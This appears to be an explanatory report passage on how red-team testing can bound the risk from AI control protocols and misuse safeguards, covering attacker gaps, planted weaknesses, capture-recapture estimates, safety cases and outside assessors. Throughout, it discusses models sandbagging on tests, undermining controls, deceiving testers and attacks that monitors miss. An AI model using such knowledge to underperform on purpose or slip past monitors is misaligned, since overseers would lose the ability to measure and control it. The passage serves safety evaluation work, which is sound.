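| | Helpful-only training removes most of these | The model underperforms only on a few important tasks, which the training didn't include |
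| | Any that remain are unlikely | The model is capable enough to hold back selectively, and nobody knows what score to expect |
| Training on the task | The model underperforms in training if it does so in the test | The training and test tasks differ |
| | Training penalises underperformance | Human graders cannot recognise the model's best work, or human demonstrators cannot match it |
| | Training removes what it penalises | There are too few examples, or the lapses are so rare that they hardly affect the training score |

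The premise about similar tasks may not hold when evaluators have few tasks. Suppose they have ten dangerous tasks and randomly choose five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back on only one of the ten, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test set. If it is, the model may still hold back on it after training, and the low score will look like a lack of ability. With thousands of tasks, a random split would put similar ones in both sets, but evaluators rarely have that many. They could train the model on the test tasks themselves, but then it might learn a skill it lacked.

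The premise about penalties has a problem with strategies that no evaluator would think of. Redwood Research gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent that imitated the experts would have lost whatever benefit came from the extra checking. If the best attack on a protocol is just as unlike anything a person would try, people can't demonstrate it and may not give it credit when they see it. Reinforcement learning can find such strategies without human examples, as it did in Go, but there may be too many possible strategies to search.

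Some abilities may not come from training on the task. Clymer considers a future model that keeps learning as it works. It might get much better at attacking over a month, even though nobody had trained it for longer than a few days at a time. Evaluators would have no training method that reliably brought out the ability it gains over that month.

Evaluators can check these premises by trying their methods on models with a known hidden ability, such as the password-locked models described earlier. Clymer expects that success on several different kinds of hidden ability would largely answer the worry that the underperformance in these models is artificial. Such tests can also show recovery only up to a level that someone has already observed, and this limitation has no similar answer, because nobody can build a control for an ability that no one has managed to bring out.

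### When different methods agree

Since the premises are hard to prove, evaluators need evidence that the test attacker has missed little. Agreement between attack methods is one kind of evidence. Suppose three methods each get past a protocol in about 10% of tasks. If the worst-case rate were much higher, all three methods would have to have missed the stronger attacks, which is unlikely when the methods have different weaknesses. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the company's plan for preventing severe harm from highly capable AI, groups red-teaming into manual testing, testing with the help of AI, algorithmic search, and attacks that target the model's training or a particular safeguard. Using one method from each group would probably provide more variety than using four versions of the same search.

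Agreement between methods is weaker evidence that they found the best attack if they can fail for the same reason. Suppose each of three methods has a 30% chance of missing the best attack. If they miss it independently, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time. But suppose 10 of those 30 percentage points come from a fault in their shared grader, which sometimes records a successful attack as a failure. All three will then miss the best attack about 11% of the time, and adding more methods that use the same grader cannot bring this below 10%.

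Evaluators should compare which tasks the methods succeed on, as well as their success rates. If two methods succeed on the same tasks, the remaining tasks are more likely to be safe, but if they succeed on different tasks, a third method might succeed on some that both missed. A difference in success rates is easier to interpret, because the weaker method's attacker gap must be at least as large as that difference.

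### When more effort stops helping

Evaluators can also increase the attacker's effort until its success rate levels off. But a plateau may mean only that the search is stuck, as attacks on image classifiers and KataGo have shown.

Restarting the search is a better check than continuing it, because a continued search tends to stay near its best attack so far, while new people or a new random start may end up somewhere else. If ten fresh starts level off at the same rate with the same kinds of attack, the limit probably comes from the method or the protocol rather than an accident of one run. Only trying a different method can show whether the method or the protocol is responsible.

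A level success rate is also evidence only about the amount of effort tested. If another 1,000 independent attempts turn up no new kind of successful attack, then by the rule of three, the chance that the next attempt finds one is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That bound still allows for one in about every 330 attempts, so it gives little assurance if the threat model allows the attacker another 10,000.

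### When the attacker finds planted weaknesses

A more direct check is to plant weaknesses in a copy of the protocol, as positive controls, and count how many the red team finds. A small number of controls gives only a rough estimate of the red team's detection rate. If it finds eight of ten, the best estimate is 80%, but the 95% lower bound is only about 49%. At that lower rate, it would miss a real weakness of the same kind about half the time.

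| Planted weaknesses found | Best estimate of detection rate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 22% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 74% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | about 72% |
| 59 of 59 | 100% | 95% |

The first row matters because weaknesses come in different kinds. If ten planted weaknesses are spread evenly over five kinds, there are two of each, and a red team that finds both weaknesses of one kind has shown a detection rate of at least 22% for that kind. Pooling all ten gives a higher figure, but that figure is an average over the mix of kinds the developer chose to plant.

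It helps if the people who plant the weaknesses don't belong to the red team and don't share its habits. A developer can also restore weaknesses that outsiders found in earlier versions, as long as the red team has not read about them. These weaknesses at least arose naturally. But nobody can plant a weakness that nobody has thought of, so the detection rate doesn't measure how well the red team finds the strategies that most threaten the substitution argument.

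### When two teams find the same things

Overlap between teams gives an estimate of how much both have missed. Ecologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one red team finds 20 weaknesses and another, working separately, finds 15, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the weaknesses there are, the total is

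15 / 0.6 = 25.

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23, so an estimated two remain. Sampling error alone could raise the total to about 28, leaving five.

This estimate assumes that the second team was as likely to find a weakness the first team had found as any other. Red teams rarely satisfy this. They read the same papers and try the easy attacks first, so their findings overlap more than chance would predict, and the estimate of what remains is too small. Suppose the protocol really has 50 weaknesses, and 25 of them are of kinds that neither team would ever try. The teams could produce exactly the same counts, and the estimate would still be two when 27 remain. If the teams instead divide the work between them, they will find few of the same weaknesses, and the estimate will be too large.

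Even a correct count of weaknesses doesn't give the failure rate. If one of the two remaining weaknesses lets an attacker through every time, the worst-case risk is 100%. The count also depends on which attacks the evaluators treat as the same weakness. If they group attacks loosely, the teams will appear to agree more often.

All four kinds of evidence can mislead if the red team has a narrow idea of what an attack looks like. Such a team may still agree with other teams, stop making progress, find everything its colleagues thought to plant, and leave a small remainder. Multiplying four small probabilities of error together would therefore be a mistake, because the errors are not independent.

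### Giving the test attacker a head start

Another way to deal with a weak test attacker is to make its job easier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that a real adversary may put in far more effort than a developer's red team, so the red team should get advantages. The developer could tell the red team exactly how the safeguards work, or loosen the thresholds at which they act.

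Let P′ be the protocol with looser thresholds. A test on P′ covers the real protocol's worst case if

R(P′, â) − R(P, â) ≥ R*(P) − R(P, â),

which means that the head start must be worth at least as much as the attacker gap. Evaluators can measure the left side by running the attacker on both versions. They can't measure the right side, so they have to argue that the head start is large enough. Altering a model instead of its inputs involves the same kind of argument.

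A looser threshold helps with attacks that the monitor rates as somewhat suspicious. In the earlier example, protocol A missed 60% of type 3 attacks, which the test attacker hardly ever used. Suppose that loosening the threshold doubles the miss rates for types 1 and 2 but doesn't change the rate for type 3, because the monitor assigns no suspicion to the type 3 attacks it misses. The test attacker's success rate rises from 2.35% to 4.1%. The worst case for the real protocol is still 60%, so a developer who took 4.1% as a cautious upper limit would underestimate it by a factor of nearly 15.

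Giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards helps more with this sort of error, because someone who reads how the monitor works may notice type 3. Loosening the thresholds is better suited to an adversary who would use the same attacks as the red team but with more patience. A developer who doesn't know which adversary to expect should do both.

*Safety Cases* describes another kind of margin, for tests of whether a model could do something dangerous. Evaluators give the model easier versions of the task, and if it manages only the easiest, the margin is the distance between that version and the real task. This margin allows for later improvements in tools and prompting. The distance is hard to turn into a number because no common scale converts "two steps easier" into percentage points of risk. Google DeepMind acknowledges that methods for turning stress tests into a figure that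 could settle whether to deploy a model are underdeveloped.

### From red-team effort to a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In Google DeepMind's plan, red-teamers pick an assumption that a safety case depends on and look for situations where it fails. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case with illustrative numbers. It imagines a developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer wants to show that the expected harm the assistant adds each year stays below a threshold. The named class of attackers is novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

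Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Contractors and participants in a public bounty then try to get the assistant to answer them. For each person, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting round the safeguards. Each answer scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unprotected assistant's. Repeated bans would interrupt the search, so the developer leaves these people's accounts open and adds the time they would have needed to return after each ban, estimated from a separate test. The developer then combines and extends the curves to get E(r), the time a person needs to get round the safeguards for r requests.

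The next step turns time into risk. Let p_pre(t) be the probability that a novice succeeds after t days with an unprotected assistant, and Q the number of requests the novice makes a day. With safeguards, the same progress takes longer, so the new probability p_post satisfies

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

The annual risk is

a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from each success, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

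Suppose that a novice needs 100 answers to have a 10% chance of success and has no chance with fewer. At five requests a day, getting them takes 20 days with an unprotected assistant. If E(100) is 40 days on the red team's curves, getting them with safeguards takes 20 + 40 = 60 days. Suppose also that half of novices would persist for 20 days but only a tenth would persist for 60. Safeguards then reduce the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 1%. With 20 attempts a year, expected successes fall from one a year to 0.2.

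The attacker gap affects this calculation through E(r). The red team's time is an upper limit on the time the best attacker would need, but a cautious risk estimate needs a lower limit. If a novice could find or buy a method that reduced E(100) from 40 days to five, the whole attempt would take 25 days. If 45% of novices would persist that long, we would expect 0.9 successes a year, almost as many as with no safeguards.

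The developer therefore has to show that the red team is at least as good as the novices. Clymer and colleagues base this argument on how the developer recruits and treats its red-teamers. The developer hires contractors for their record of defeating safeguards, pays them a bonus for results and drops those who do much worse than the rest. None of them owns shares in the company or has any other reason to want the assistant released. They know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice would, and may attempt the requests in any order, which a novice with a real project could not do. The developer also avoids training the safeguards on the red team's attempts, except through the routine fixes it would make in normal use, because the safeguards might otherwise become good at stopping these particular people.

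The stated premise is that individual red-teamers are more competent "on average" than individual novices. That may be enough to estimate expected harm if novices work alone and find their own methods. It is not enough for a worst-case claim, which depends on the best novice, or if one person publishes a method that everyone else can copy.

The imaginary developer handles copying by continuing to test after release. The red team may spend months searching for methods, and may look for them online or buy them with a novice's budget. If the estimated risk is heading for the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a method that defeats every safeguard. In their example, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because a novice needs a long time to complete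 an attempt even with full help. The safety case therefore only has to bound risk about a month ahead, which is much easier than bounding it for the life of the assistant.

This reasoning does not extend to harms that take only a few requests or a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. They also call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Choosing cautious values for every parameter would make the estimate safer, but might raise so many false alarms that developers stopped paying attention. The month is a placeholder for however long a real developer would need.

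### Rules on elicitation, and outside assessors

Several of these premises concern how hard a developer tried, and a developer has an interest in the answer. Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to state-of-the-art elicitation when they evaluate models that could pose systemic risks. They also commit to guard against poor elicitation and models that deceive their testers, and to at least match the elicitation that realistic misusers could achieve. This last requirement is the substitution argument for human adversaries, written as a rule. Like the argument, it depends heavily on who counts as a realistic misuser.

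Outside assessors can check such claims only if they can see how the company ran its tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, which is also a condition on red-teamers in the misuse safety case. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, as Сизов reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic gave up the right to block publication but can still require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal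 was justified.

Earlier reviews worked differently. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's conclusions using only Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. Reviewers who see only the company's report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't find out whether the red team had enough time or whether someone left out an awkward result.

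Even when an assessor has access to the evidence, others may be unable to check the assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) dealt with how far AI is speeding up the company's research, not with robustness. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the removals, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". If a safety case rested on evidence of this kind, the public would have to trust the assessor instead of the developer. That is an improvement if the assessor is competent and independent, but readers still could not check the margin.

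OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside the company with access limited to an agreed scope. They will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI's evaluations could bring out such behaviour. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which would tell readers what it could not examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, which is close to asking whether a test would have found a problem if there were one.

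Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the access does not meet the pledge.

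The length of access matters as well as its depth. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model, shortly before release, could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. An assessor who sees only the finished model has to trust the company that the tested protocol is the one in use.

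### The objection that nobody can bound an unknown attack

Even someone who accepts all of this could object that the best attack is unknown, and that no amount of evidence about known attacks can limit what an unknown one would do. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the related point that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that this risk is hard to bound with confidence even a few months ahead. On the substitution argument, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that they know of no reliable way to demonstrate that a red team is better at defeating safeguards than the AI system it stands in for.

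The objection is correct if a bound has to hold for every possible attacker with certainty. Only a certified bound comes close to that, and only for the class its proof covers. But the substitution argument only needs a reason to think that the named adversaries would not find, in the stated period, a much better attack than the test attacker found. Evaluators can have such a reason without knowing the best attack. For novices over a month, they can give one by comparing people, money and time. They could be wrong, but engineers and insurers routinely make this sort of judgement too.

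The objection is much stronger when the adversary is a model more capable than anyone on the red team. Evaluators then have no independent measure of the adversary's skill, and they are least likely to think of the attacks they most need to know about. A head start may still help, though we can only guess how much, because a red team can usually try again after a failure, while a deployed model may not be able to.

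One honest response is to attach a probability to the claim itself. Suppose evaluators are 90% confident that worst-case risk is at most 10%, and can say nothing about the case in which they are wrong. The best attacker might then always succeed, so the expected failure rate could be as high as

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100% = 19%.

Improving the protocol until the claimed limit is 1% would reduce this to 10.9%. Raising confidence to 99% while leaving the limit at 10% would have the same effect. Once the measured risk is low, most of the remaining risk comes from doubt about the test attacker, and further improving the protocol against that attacker does little to reduce it. If a developer can't accept a failure rate of even 1%, the evaluators would have to be more than 99% sure that they had missed nothing important. Agreement between methods, a success rate that has levelled off, planted weaknesses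 and overlapping finds are unlikely to justify that much confidence when the adversary is more capable than the searchers.
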